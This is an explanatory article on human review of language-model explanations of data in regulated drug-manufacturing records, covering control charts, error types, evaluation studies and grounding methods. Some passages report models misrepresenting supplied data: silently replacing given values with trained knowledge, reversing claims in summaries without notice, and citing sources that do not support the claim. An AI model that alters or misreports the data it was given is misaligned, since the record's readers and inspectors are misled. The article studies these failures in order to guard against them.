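# Human review of language-model explanations of data in regulated records: grounding, number checking and sign-off

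## What is being reviewed, and why does it matter that it is a record?

Human review of language-model explanations is a quality practice in industries where the law regulates records. When a measurement looks unusual, a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) drafts a short explanation, and a trained person decides whether it may enter the company's official files. Drug manufacturing is a good example because drug makers have to put so much in writing and inspectors read it.

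### Records that inspectors read

A regulated record is a document that law or an official standard requires an organisation to keep, and that inspectors may rely on. For medicines, the requirement comes from good manufacturing practice (GMP), the official rules for making them, which are called current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) in the United States. The US rules in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, generally require a manufacturer to keep a batch's records for at least one year after the batch expires. Records for a tablet with a three-year shelf life are therefore kept for at least four years. Throughout that time, inspectors must have ready access to the records and may copy them.

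Colleagues misled by a wrong figure in an email can write back and ask about it, but an inspector may read a wrong figure in a record three years later, when the person who wrote it has changed jobs. The manufacturer must also review its own records at least once a year, including a representative number of batches, complaints, recalls and past investigations, to decide whether its specifications or procedures need changing. A wrong cause recorded in March can therefore affect how the company makes the product the following year.

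Some of these records are explanations. Under the same regulations, a manufacturer must thoroughly investigate any "unexplained discrepancy" and any batch that fails a specification (a limit the product must meet), even if the batch has already shipped. The manufacturer must extend the investigation to other batches and products that may share the problem, and write a record of it that includes the conclusions and follow-up.

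"Unexplained discrepancy" is a broad phrase. The regulations give the example of a production yield outside its expected range. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Questions and Answers Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements Records and Reports* also applies the provision to waste. If a process discards more material than usual, the manufacturer may need to find out why, even if nothing has failed.

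### Control charts and signals

A company needs a definition of normal before it can notice that a process has departed from it. A statistical signal is a result or pattern that a preset statistical rule marks as unlikely to be ordinary variation. The classic tool for finding such signals is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*.

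The chart plots one measurement across successive batches. Its centre line marks the mean, which is the average result when the process runs as it should. The standard deviation measures how far individual results typically fall from the mean. Two other lines, the control limits, are usually three standard deviations above and below the mean.

NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, gives the arithmetic for control limits set three standard deviations from the mean. If results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability that a point falls beyond a given limit by chance is 0.00135, or 0.0027 for both limits together, which is one false alarm in about 370 points. A plant that charts twenty measurements on every batch should therefore expect a false alarm every eighteen or nineteen batches, and someone has to investigate each one. This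 workload is a large part of the appeal of automatic drafting.

The limits are a convention. NIST describes the customary risk of about two in a thousand as "purely arbitrary". A company could choose tighter limits and catch real changes sooner, but it would spend more time looking for causes that do not exist. The false-alarm rate also depends on the shape of the data. For counts of rare events that follow a Poisson distribution with an average of 0.8 per sample, the probability of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit by chance is 0.009, several times the figure for normally distributed data. A point outside the limits is therefore a good reason to look for a cause, but it does not prove that there is one. Something can also change while every point stays inside the limits. For example, if the first 25 of 30 points lie above the centre line and the last five lie below it, something has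 probably changed.

Control limits come from the past behaviour of the process, while a specification sets what the product must achieve to be acceptable, whatever the process usually does. Newcomers often confuse the two, but a batch of medicine can fall outside its control limits and still be acceptable.

Industry has a name for that situation. Pazhayattil, in *Continued Process Verification*, describes the work of an expert group at PDA, a drug-manufacturing association, which called results outside the control limits "yellow flags" and kept them apart from specification failures. The group's decision tree offers three responses:

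- An isolated event outside the process explains the drift, and the company treats it as such.
- The variation is ordinary after all, and the company may have grounds to recalculate its limits.
- Something specific has changed in the process, and the company must investigate, find the root cause and fix it.

Pazhayattil also points out that no regulatory guidance tells companies how to react to these signals, and that FDA's guidance on process validation warns against overreacting to single events. The legal duty to explain a yellow flag in writing is therefore less explicit than the duty to explain a failed specification. In practice the difference is smaller than it looks, because whatever the company decides about a signal has to withstand later regulatory scrutiny, as Pazhayattil says, and a decision is hard to defend if nobody wrote down the reasons for it.

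### A fictional example: batches 38 to 41

Suppose a company makes a tablet and tests its dissolution, the percentage of the active ingredient that dissolves within a set time. Past batches have a mean of 84.0 % and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The control limits are three standard deviations from the mean, at 79.5 % and 88.5 %. The specification sets a minimum of 75 %. The last four batches gave the following results.

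| Batch | Dissolution | Standard deviations from the mean | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 83.1 % | −0.6 | |
| 39 | 81.9 % | −1.4 | first batch with excipient lot E-17 |
| 40 | 80.7 % | −2.2 | |
| 41 | 78.6 % | −3.6 | below the lower control limit |

An excipient is any ingredient other than the drug itself, such as a binder or a filler. Batch 41 lies (78.6 − 84.0) / 1.5 = −3.6 standard deviations from the mean. If the results are normally distributed, chance alone would give a value that low about once in 6,300 batches. It is a signal. It is not a failure, because 78.6 % is still 3.6 percentage points above the minimum. (That the figure 3.6 turns up twice, with two meanings, is a coincidence of the example, and the sort of coincidence that makes numbers in prose awkward to check.)

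The company now needs a narrative, the prose that explains the signal in the record. A careful narrative might read: "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 % and above the specification minimum of 75 %. Dissolution has fallen with each batch since batch 38. Batch 39 was the first to contain excipient lot E-17. The data do not establish whether the lot caused the fall."

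The last sentence matters most. The timing fits lot E-17, but it fits anything else that changed around batch 39 equally well, such as a worn part in the tablet press or a drifting laboratory instrument. The possible causes call for different actions. If the lot caused the drop, the company should look at every other product that contains it. If the instrument caused it, the tablets may be fine and the past few weeks of test results may be wrong. Waiting is also risky, because two more drops as large as the last one would bring the product to 74.4 %, below its specification.

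### How a language model comes to write a false sentence

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict how a text continues. It writes one word or piece of a word at a time, each added to the text so far. Given the table above, it will usually produce a decent paragraph, but this procedure does not check the finished sentences against the table. For example, "Batch 41 failed its specification after lot E-17 slowed dissolution" reads like a typical investigation report, but it is wrong about the failure and gives an unsupported cause. The model's fluency comes from its training on language in general, so it does not show whether a particular sentence is true. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists misread results, inaccurate numbers, omissions and misplaced emphasis among the risks of model-written regulatory documents.

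### From source data to stored record

The safeguards on such a draft form a chain. For batch 41 it would work like this:

1. The company assembles the source data, the values and facts supplied to the model: the four results, the mean and standard deviation, both kinds of limit, and the note on lot E-17. It confines the model to these.
2. The model writes a draft.
3. Ordinary software runs a numeric check, a fixed rule that compares the numbers in the draft with the source data. Any number that the software cannot match stays marked as unverified.
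4. A qualified person, someone with the training and authority for the task, reads the draft against the data and records a disposition: accept, correct, reject or send for investigation.
5. The company stores the final text as a record, together with the data and the decision behind it.

The review chain is much better at catching differences between the text and the source data than at catching errors in the source data. If someone enters 78.6 as 76.8, the model will probably repeat 76.8, the numeric check will find a match, and a reviewer who compares the draft only with the supplied values will not notice the error.

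Pharma Focus Europe's *Generative AI in Pharma* describes a company that adopted much the same sequence after its first attempt at drafting with a model left the time needed to produce an approved document essentially unchanged. It then stopped using the model for documents where it "was inventing rather than assembling", had software check every figure in a draft against the statistical output before anyone opened it, and moved seven experienced writers permanently from writing to reviewing. A year later, the time needed to produce an approved clinical study report had fallen by about 60%. The article does not name the company, so its account illustrates the design but is weak evidence for its benefits.

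The same chain fits other regulated work. In drug safety, the source data are reports of patients who fell ill after taking a medicine, and the draft is a case narrative for a safety expert to assess. Cossio and Pazos, in *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, tested Google's Gemini model as the drafter. *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024) covers a model that turned Japanese case reports into English ones. Software compared the drug names and adverse events in the two versions, and drug-safety experts then classified the errors in the output. That automatic check works on names, while the tablet example needs one for numbers. These are single cases, but a drug-safety signal (a side effect that turns up more often than expected) would go through the same steps. A fraud alert at a bank would too.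 A rule flags a payment, a model could draft the reasons from the transaction data, software could compare the amounts and dates, and an analyst would decide whether to close or escalate the case before the bank files the result.

### What companies use it for

There is little public evidence of real use, and most of it concerns deviation reports, which explain departures from approved instructions or standards. These reports closely resemble control-chart narratives, though a deviation may involve no statistics.

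The best-documented case is a failure at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which received a warning letter from FDA in April 2026. BioSpace, a life-sciences news outlet, reported that the letter was apparently FDA's first to address AI in drug manufacturing explicitly. The company had used AI to generate operating procedures, product specifications and master production records, and its quality unit (the department that US rules make responsible for approving such documents) had not adequately reviewed them. When inspectors asked why the company had never validated its process, staff said the AI agent had not identified the requirement. FDA rejected that explanation, and Purolea has since stopped making drugs.

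Companies that are happy with the technology give less detailed accounts. In BioSpace's *Drugmakers Hail Early Wins in AI-Driven Transformation of Manufacturing*, a Sanofi spokesperson said that AI had "drastically" cut the time to close minor deviations. The spokesperson gave no figure and didn't say whether the AI was a language model. In *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management*, Arora describes a method in which an investigator answers set questions (what happened, when, who will correct it) and Microsoft's Copilot assembles the answers into a report that qualified staff must review and approve. The post cites early results from one contract testing laboratory, also without numbers.

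Several large manufacturers are at the trial stage. GSK's site at Jurong in Singapore built an "Investigation Report Maker" for deviation reports, and EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board, reports savings of 5,000 man-days a year, a figure projected from tests of a prototype. According to EDB's *Examples of Gen AI Solutions from AI Trailblazers*, the developers worked with open-source and synthetic data, and the tool drafted reports "for initial review" from the input of engineers and chemists. *MSD explores applying generative AI to improve the deviation management process*, by Salami and Vyas, describes a searchable store of past deviations and findings, which the company is exploring as a way to help with new cases.

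Other uses are still plans or proposals. Biogen told BioSpace that it sees a near-term opportunity in automating the search for root causes, and Moderna wants employees to explore trends by chatting with the company's data. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026) suggests using generative AI for draft reports and trend analysis, always with a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review the output before anyone uses it. *It's Not the AI,... It's the Way You Use It* (2025) draws on expert interviews to propose that the model play devil's advocate and challenge the investigator's reasoning.

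*Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) reviews AI in routine process monitoring, where control charts are used and where one would most expect to find model-written explanations of signals. Its cases are image analysis of granules, prediction of equipment failures and clustering of past deviations to suggest causes. People review the output in all three, but in none does a language model write the explanation of a signal. The company accounts above also don't show any named manufacturer routinely using a language model to draft control-chart narratives. Regulation may be part of the reason. PharmTech (2026) reports that the European Union's draft Annex 22 on AI would bar language models from critical GMP uses and allow them only in non-critical work overseen by qualified staff.

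## How do models go wrong when they describe data they were given?

A draft about batch 41 can go wrong in at least six ways even when the model's source data contains every correct value, and in three of them all the digits in the draft are right.

| Error | Sentence about batch 41 | What is wrong | Wrong digit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented number | "Batch 41 had a moisture content of 2.3 %." | The source data contain no moisture result. | Yes |
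| Misattributed number | "Batch 41 dissolved 80.7 %." | 80.7 % is the result for batch 40. | Yes, but 80.7 does occur in the source data |
| Wrong derived number | "Dissolution fell by 3.5 percentage points from batch 38 to batch 41." | 83.1 − 78.6 = 4.5 | Yes |
| Wrong direction or comparison word | "At 78.6 %, batch 41 lies above the lower control limit of 79.5 %." | It lies below the limit. | No |
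| Unsupported cause | "Excipient lot E-17 lowered the dissolution of batch 41 to 78.6 %." | The data show only that the timing fits. | No |
| Omission of a material fact | "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 % and met its specification minimum of 75 %." | The batch also fell below its control limit. | No |

A model describing data can invent a number that has no basis in the source. It can also misattribute a number by reporting a value from the source for the wrong item, time or measure, and a reviewer who searches the table for that value will still find it. It can also miscalculate a derived number, such as a difference or a percentage change, which is not in the source but can be computed from it.

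The omission is unusual because the sentence is entirely true, yet an inspector who read it alone would not know that the batch had set off an alarm. Whether a missing fact is material depends on what the text is for. A narrative could leave out the result for batch 38 without much harm, but the control limit is the reason the company is writing the narrative.

### People marking errors

The most direct way to measure fidelity is to give people the text and the data and ask them to highlight every error in the text. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, developed a careful version of this method and tested it on 21 computer-written basketball reports, which averaged 289 words. Three paid annotators marked each report, categorized the errors and supplied corrections, and disagreements were settled by majority. To qualify,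 annotators had to find 70% of the known errors in a test text. Of the 18 people who attempted the test, ten made no effort and only four passed. Each report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. The systems that wrote those reports are long obsolete, so current models shouldn't be expected to make that many errors, but the disagreements between annotators are still relevant. One of the three annotators had marked no error for 42 of the 184 wrong numbers (23%) and 27 of the 80 wrong words (34%). Thomson and Reiter looked into such cases and concluded that the annotator had usually missed a real error. People seem to miss wrong words more often than wrong numbers, although 80 cases from one sport are weak evidence.

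Later rechecks give more reason for caution about human marks. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a recheck of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A model proposed possible errors, people confirmed or dismissed them, and 128 of the summaries were found to contain factual inconsistencies. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) reinspected 108 error marks that crowdworkers, all of whom had passed a qualifying task, had made on generated weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. They judged 49 of the marks fully correct and 31 plainly wrong, and most of the rest pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong category. They also note that the method suits omissions poorly, since there is no word to highlight when something has been left out.

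Thomson and Reiter also asked annotators to mark what was false in the real world, so an invented statement that happened to be true did not count as an error. That standard is reasonable for sports news but bad for a regulated record, where a statement should rest on something the company knew when it signed. If an investigation later shows that lot E-17 did slow dissolution, the sentence saying so was still a guess when it was written.

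### Reading the values back out

A cheaper approach is to have software extract the facts from the finished text and compare them with the source. Thomson and Reiter tested one such metric against their annotators' marks. It found 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names, and by design it could not find wrong words. Developers had used the same metric to report scores above 90% for their systems.

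Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, used language models for the extraction. They started with 1,190 patient records, each with 11 attributes such as age, chest-pain type, blood pressure and cholesterol. The procedure had four steps:

1. A language model wrote each record up as a paragraph in the style of a doctor's note.
2. The model compared the paragraph with the record and corrected any faults it found.
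3. The model extracted the values from the corrected paragraph and turned them back into the original codes.
4. The researchers compared these values with the record, field by field. Categories had to agree exactly, and numbers had to lie within 0.5 of the original.

The average score was 94.61 %, but only 539 narratives (45.3 %) matched on every field. The other 54.7 % had at least one mismatch, even after the correction step. The published figures would be consistent with 596 narratives having one mismatch among their 11 fields and 55 having two, which makes 706 mismatches in 13,090 fields, or 5.4 %. The error rate that matters to a person who has to sign a whole narrative is the 54.7 % per narrative, not the 5.4 % per field.

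If mismatches fell at random, about 138 narratives should have had two or more, but only 55 did. So many narratives with exactly one mismatch may mean that a single field kept failing. Chest pain type is one candidate. A sample narrative in the paper describes a patient's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina", but Maliha and Kabir list typical angina first among the four types and "asymptomatic" fourth. If the codes follow the order of the list, the narrative wrongly describes a patient without angina as having typical angina.

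The tolerance of 0.5 works well for some fields and badly for others. Blood pressure comes in whole numbers, so a margin below 0.5 amounts to an exact match. ST depression, an electrocardiogram measurement, rarely exceeds a few millimetres, so 1.4 would pass for 1.0. The margin would also be far too wide for the tablet. The batch at 79.3 % is below the lower control limit of 79.5 %, but a narrative that reported 79.7 % would put it above the limit and still count as a match.

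Using a model for the extraction adds errors in both directions. The model can misread a correct sentence, which lowers a good narrative's score, or extract the right value from a faulty sentence, which hides the error. In the sample narrative, the digit 4 is right beside the doubtful description, so a model could recover the right code from a sentence that would mislead a doctor. Maliha and Kabir report no human check of the extraction, so it is unclear how many of the 706 mismatches are errors in the narratives. The score also ignores anything outside the 11 fields, so the sample narrative is not penalized for adding that the patient's blood pressure "may contribute to her cardiovascular risk profile", although the prompt ruled out additional medical assumptions.

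### A second model as judge

The third method is to give another language model the data and the text and ask it for a score or a list of errors. Its low price is a large part of its appeal. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues estimate that marking 1,000 texts costs about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini.

A judge can also consider a whole sentence at once, which extraction cannot do. In *ChartFI*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of verifying chart descriptions and got the best results from direct judgement by a model. They argue that splitting a description into pieces breaks the links between them. In the batch 41 narrative, for example, "below" has meaning only together with the result and the limit it connects.

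A model acting as a judge can be misled by the text it is checking. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look for table values that other models had miscited or left out when answering questions. It missed some of these errors because the answers were persuasive. The researchers then gave it the correct answer to each question along with the table, and a manual inspection put its accuracy at 92.67%. This fix requires a known correct answer, which a company doesn't have when it drafts the narrative for a new signal.

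The choice of judge model can also change the finding. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models describe implausible facts less faithfully than true ones. The study compared several judges with human scores for 540 texts on a scale from 1 to 5. The best judge, Claude Opus 5, matched the human score exactly in 67.6% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview did so in 54.8%. The penalty for false facts was tiny with Kimi K3 as the judge, but three to four times as large with DeepSeek on the same texts. A company that relied on DeepSeek would have blamed the writing models for an effect that came largely from the judge.

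Judges are better at ranking systems than at assessing a single text. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026) found a correlation above 0.90 between GPT-5.1's and human annotators' rankings of whole systems. That helps a company choose a model, but the 67.6 % is a better guide for a reviewer, who needs to know whether a particular draft is wrong.

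### Error rates since 2024

In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) had three open models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) describe fresh data, which they had collected from public sources so that the models could not have seen it in training. The texts were fluent, but both human annotators and GPT-4 found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of them.

Song and colleagues reran this test with newer models and used GPT-5.1 to count the errors. The input lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

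| Task | Average input, in tokens | Errors per text, GPT-4.1 | Errors per text, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of a person, place or thing | 122 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Ice hockey report | 335 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Phone description | 1,280 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| Weather forecast | 3,294 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Caption for a health statistic over time | 3,742 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

An average of 0.12 errors per text means that at most 12% of the texts contained an error, so the improvement since 2024 is large. The models generally did better on short inputs than on long ones, though the phone descriptions were an exception for GPT-4.1. Thomson and Reiter suggested, as an opinion rather than a rule, that reports supporting clinical decisions would need fewer than 0.001 errors each. GPT-4.1's best result is 120 times that limit.

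Results for small tables are worse when the model has to draw a conclusion. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) asked four open models for one-sentence claims about recent Wikipedia tables. The prompts asked for particular kinds of claim, such as a comparison, a count or a superlative. Crowdworkers marked roughly 23 to 38% of the claims about these tables as incorrect or misleading, depending on the model and the mix of topics. These rates are for single sentences, so a narrative of several sentences is more likely to contain an error. One model wrote that a film had won the most awards at a festival, but the table listed only that film's awards, so it could not support the claim even if every entry was correct.

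Yang and colleagues tested whether models cite table values correctly. Across nine small and medium-sized models, between 5.7 and 46 % of responses to one set of table questions contained a miscited or missing value. One of the nine, Qwen3-8B, made these errors in 33.6 % of responses to questions about financial reports and 18.5 % of its prose descriptions of tables. Explicitly instructing it not to omit or miscite anything lowered its rate on the main question set only from 14.0 to 12.5 %. The counts include errors in intermediate reasoning, some of which would not appear in a finished text. Still, nearly half of Qwen3-8B's faulty responses on the main question set ended in the correct answer, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the numbers leading up to it are correct.

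The lowest error rates come from the simplest task. Kochelka and colleagues asked nine open models to restate between one and nine facts in a sentence or a few sentences. For the two largest models, each type of error (an unsupported addition, a missing fact, a wrong relation and so on) appeared in roughly 1% of texts or fewer. By Kimi K3's count, at most about 4% of texts contained any error, but Kimi K3 was somewhat more lenient than the human annotators, so the true figure may be higher. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, found unsupported information in around 10 to 15% of ChatGPT's descriptions of similar data.

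In some of the remaining errors, the models replaced the data they were given with information learned in training. Kochelka and colleagues deliberately supplied a false date, 2013, for the Battle of White Mountain. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct date, although its instructions were to preserve every value exactly. In a drug company, a model could similarly replace the dissolution limit the company has set for a tablet with the usual limit for that type of tablet.

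### What carries over to batch 41

The batch 41 table has four results, a handful of limits and one remark, so it is about the same size as the inputs Kochelka and colleagues used. Fidelity in their experiment fell as the number of facts rose, and a table with four rows gives a model few chances to pick the wrong cell. A large current model probably copies a wrong value into only a few per cent of such drafts. At a rate of 4 %, a site that writes 200 narratives a year would still send eight faulty drafts to its reviewers. This estimate is rough because most of the facts in the experiment were names, places and dates, and none was a process measurement to one decimal place. The researchers also used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only as judges, so the strongest models of 2026 may write more accurately than these rates suggest.

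Besides copying data, a narrative about a signal has to compare a result with two kinds of limit, describe a trend and say something about causes. The comparisons are closer to the *FreshTab* claims, where error rates were several times higher. That range of 23 to 38 % is probably too pessimistic for batch 41, because the models tested were older and were often prompted for more elaborate claims than "below the lower control limit". The true rate may lie anywhere between the rates found in the two experiments.

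These studies give no usable rate for unsupported causes because none of them counted such causes separately. Their tasks, such as restating facts about a battle or a phone, are also much less likely to prompt speculation than the note on lot E-17. Some benchmarks even reward adding causes. Wang and colleagues treat using expert knowledge to explain why the data look as they do as a mark of a good chart description. That is sensible for a scientific chart when researchers have established the cause, but a developer who tuned a model to score well on such a test might get one that blames the excipient without evidence.

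A company can measure how often its own drafts give an unsupported cause, but a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If careful readers find no unsupported cause in 100 drafts, and have missed none, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

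## How can a model be confined to the data it is given?

Grounding means confining a model's statements to the source data and linking each statement to the item that supports it. There are roughly six ways to do it, and a company can combine them. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and includes only what software can guarantee, however badly the model performs.

| Method | Guarantee for the batch 41 draft |
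|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the supplied data | None |
| Closed input | No value from another document reached the model |
| Citation on each sentence | Each cited row exists, if software checks it |
| Fixed schema | Every required field is there and has the right type |
| Symbolic references | Each inserted value is identical to a value in the source data |
| Fixed templates | Every sentence has a form that people approved in advance |

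None of these guarantees is that the draft is true.

### Instructions

The prompt for batch 41 might read: "Explain this result using only the table below. Do not add facts." A model would probably answer something like "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 %." That is correct, but the model generated the digits itself. If it had written 80.7 %, the sentence would have looked just as good.

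Instructing a model to use only the supplied document works well when the task is to repeat a stated fact. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models a one-sentence document with a false answer to a factual question, such as the wrong director for a film, and told them to answer only from that document. On 100 questions, all five followed the document almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, with the document still provided, they followed the document in only 6 to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The study is by one independent researcher, and most of its questions concern creative works, so it provides little evidence about measurements.

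In the same study, without any special instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accepted a contradicting document about 98 to 99% of the time, but only about 85% of the time if they had already given their own answer in the same conversation. A company should therefore start each draft in a fresh session rather than in a chat where someone has just asked the model why dissolution usually falls.

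Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, got much worse results from a similar instruction. They told six models to rely solely on a passage and asked multiple-choice questions that took some interpretation. Every model did worse when the passage contradicted what it had learned in training, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points on implausible passages. The models could still copy a sentence out of such passages almost as well as before. The two studies are probably compatible, because Jeripity Venkata's questions needed little more than copying. A narrative needs both copying, as in "78.6 %", and interpretation, as in "dissolution has fallen with each batch".

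Stronger wording in the prompt seems to make little difference to faithfulness. Kochelka and colleagues reran their data-to-text experiment, this time telling the models to treat every supplied fact as authoritative and not to correct, hedge or refuse. The average faithfulness score changed by 0.012 on a scale from 1 to 5, and nearly half of the texts were identical.

### Which values do models override?

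In that experiment, a conflict between data and training had an average effect of only about 0.05 points on the same scale. But the average obscures the cases that matter here, such as the false date for the Battle of White Mountain that one model silently corrected. It would help to know which values are at risk of being changed this way.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found that the further a value in a document was from the answer a model gave without the document, the less often the model adopted it. They altered facts in documents, including drug dosages, and asked six models about them. In three of the six sets of questions, they multiplied the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 45 mg when given a document with that dose, but went back to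 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. The models also kept a wrong answer of their own over a correct document in about 4 to 7% of cases.

That could be a problem when explaining statistical signals, since a signal is by definition an unusual value. The risk is small for batch 41, because its result is only about 6 % below the historical mean, while the smallest change to a number in *ClashEval* was 20 %. The model also has no learned expectation for this particular tablet. The risk would be greater for an impurity at ten times its usual level, or for a company limit that differs from a well-known industry standard. These are 2024 models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones, but the pattern is plausible enough to test for.

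Sensitive content is the other risky category. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how faithfully 22 model versions summarized 940 pairs of short institutional documents. The documents in each pair were identical except for their central claim, which agreed with what models believe in one and conflicted with it in the other. All 22 versions were less faithful to the conflicting claims, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and the larger and more heavily safety-trained models tended to be worse. Prompts meant to fix the problem did not remove it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning first often made it worse.

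How a model fails matters more than how often it fails, because a refusal wastes a few minutes, whereas a reversed claim in fluent prose could get into a record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on safety-related documents it refused to write the summary in 46.6 % of cases and reversed the claim without notice in only 1.3 %. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim without notice in 46.9 % of cases.

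Control-chart narratives about dissolution are unlikely to trigger this. Drug-safety narratives are more likely to, for example when a patient's doctor blames a vaccine in a case report. The narrative has to report what the doctor said, whether or not the doctor was right.

A model's doubts about its data can still be useful. In Kochelka and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Scout rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. This was a failure of fidelity, but the objection would be useful if 1848 were a typing error. Zahraei and colleagues accepted a summary if it reported the claim as written and put an explicit disclaimer separately. The same rule would suit a regulated record, with the supplied value in the draft and any doubt in a note to the reviewer.

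### A closed input

A closed input contains only the relevant table. The model has no web search, no archive of old investigations and no data from other products, so it cannot, for example, copy a dissolution limit from the wrong tablet's file. This guarantee is easy to provide, but it covers only documents, and the model can still draw on what it learned in training.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, measured how much this matters for tables. They made a copy of a football database with false but consistent facts, such as different capitals, stadiums and birth dates, and asked models 214 matched questions about each version. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied tables.

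| Type of question | GPT-5.4-Mini, real facts | GPT-5.4-Mini, false facts | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, real facts | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, false facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one row | 100 % | 100 % | 98 % | 100 % |
| Connect several tables | 95 % | 85 % | 95 % | 89 % |
| Find, order or compare rows first | 77 % | 58 % | 95 % | 89 % |

Models can reliably read a single cell even when it contradicts common knowledge, but they make more errors when they have to work something out. GPT-5.4-Mini's score also fell 23 points from the easiest to the hardest questions when all the facts were real, so conflict with what the model learned in training explains only part of the difficulty. Both models are small commercial models, and larger ones may do better.

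Confining a model to its data is a disadvantage when those data are wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) includes a test of AdaCAD, a technique that gives a supplied document more weight when it conflicts with what the model would otherwise predict. AdaCAD had the second-highest score of the methods compared when the document was correct. When someone had altered the document, the model did worse with AdaCAD than without it, because the technique cannot distinguish a correct document from an altered one. Likewise, a perfectly confined model will repeat a typing error in the source data.

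### A citation on each sentence

The next step is to make the model cite its source for each sentence. For batch 41, the draft might then read: "Batch 41 dissolved 78.6 %, below the lower control limit of 79.5 % (row 41; limits). Excipient lot E-17 slowed dissolution (row 39, remark)."

Both citations lead to real places in the source data. The first supports its sentence, but the second leads to a remark that batch 39 was the first to contain lot E-17, which isn't evidence that the lot slowed anything. Software can confirm that row 39 exists, but somebody has to read the row to see that it doesn't support the claim.

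A model writes a citation the same way it writes everything else, by predicting what comes next. The citation is therefore a separate claim ("row 39 supports this") that can be wrong independently of the statement it is attached to. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Liu and colleagues showed that AI search engines frequently cite sources that do not support the statements attached to them, and Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores a citation by whether the cited passage entails the claim.

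Newer models still distort the sources they cite. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) collected answers from ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. They classed 30.6% as distorting the source, with rates from 12.3% to 44.9% depending on the model. In most of these cases, the page contained nothing like the claim. The scoring was done by a model, GPT-4o-mini, but its scores agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

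That figure is surely too high for batch 41. Web pages are long and messy, and the prompt gave no instructions about citations, whereas a table with four rows leaves little room for error. Seo and colleagues' result is better read as evidence that a citation alone does not show that the source supports the claim. Citations still help a reviewer, who can go straight to row 39 instead of searching for the basis of the claim.

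### A fixed schema

A schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the type of value each may hold. For batch 41, it might require a batch number, a result, a limit and one of the words "below", "at" or "above". Software can enforce the schema as the model writes, by blocking any text that would break the format, or it can check the finished answer and ask the model again if the check fails.

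Models now follow schemas very reliably, but this is little evidence that the values are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from text into set fields. GPT-5.4, which scored highest overall, met the schema in 99.3 % of its answers, but only 79.8 % of its values matched the reference exactly. The best result for any model on ordinary text was 83.0 %. Exact matching is harsh, since "United States" scores zero where the reference has "American". Singh and colleagues also work for a vendor in this market.

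A check by human annotators points the same way. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) reports that annotators went through 100 extractions, every one of which met its schema, and changed 272 of the 858 values. (An older model had not necessarily done worse than GPT-5.6 would have: GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the schema in about 98 to 99 % of cases, but the annotators did not check their values.)

The extractions came from the same model that supplied the dataset's first drafts, so the result illustrates the gap between format and content but does not estimate how current models would perform.

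Enforcing a format can hide errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which tested small models, found that strict enforcement turned some visibly broken answers into well-formed wrong ones. Software can repair a broken format by querying the model again, but a well-formed wrong answer doesn't trigger another query.

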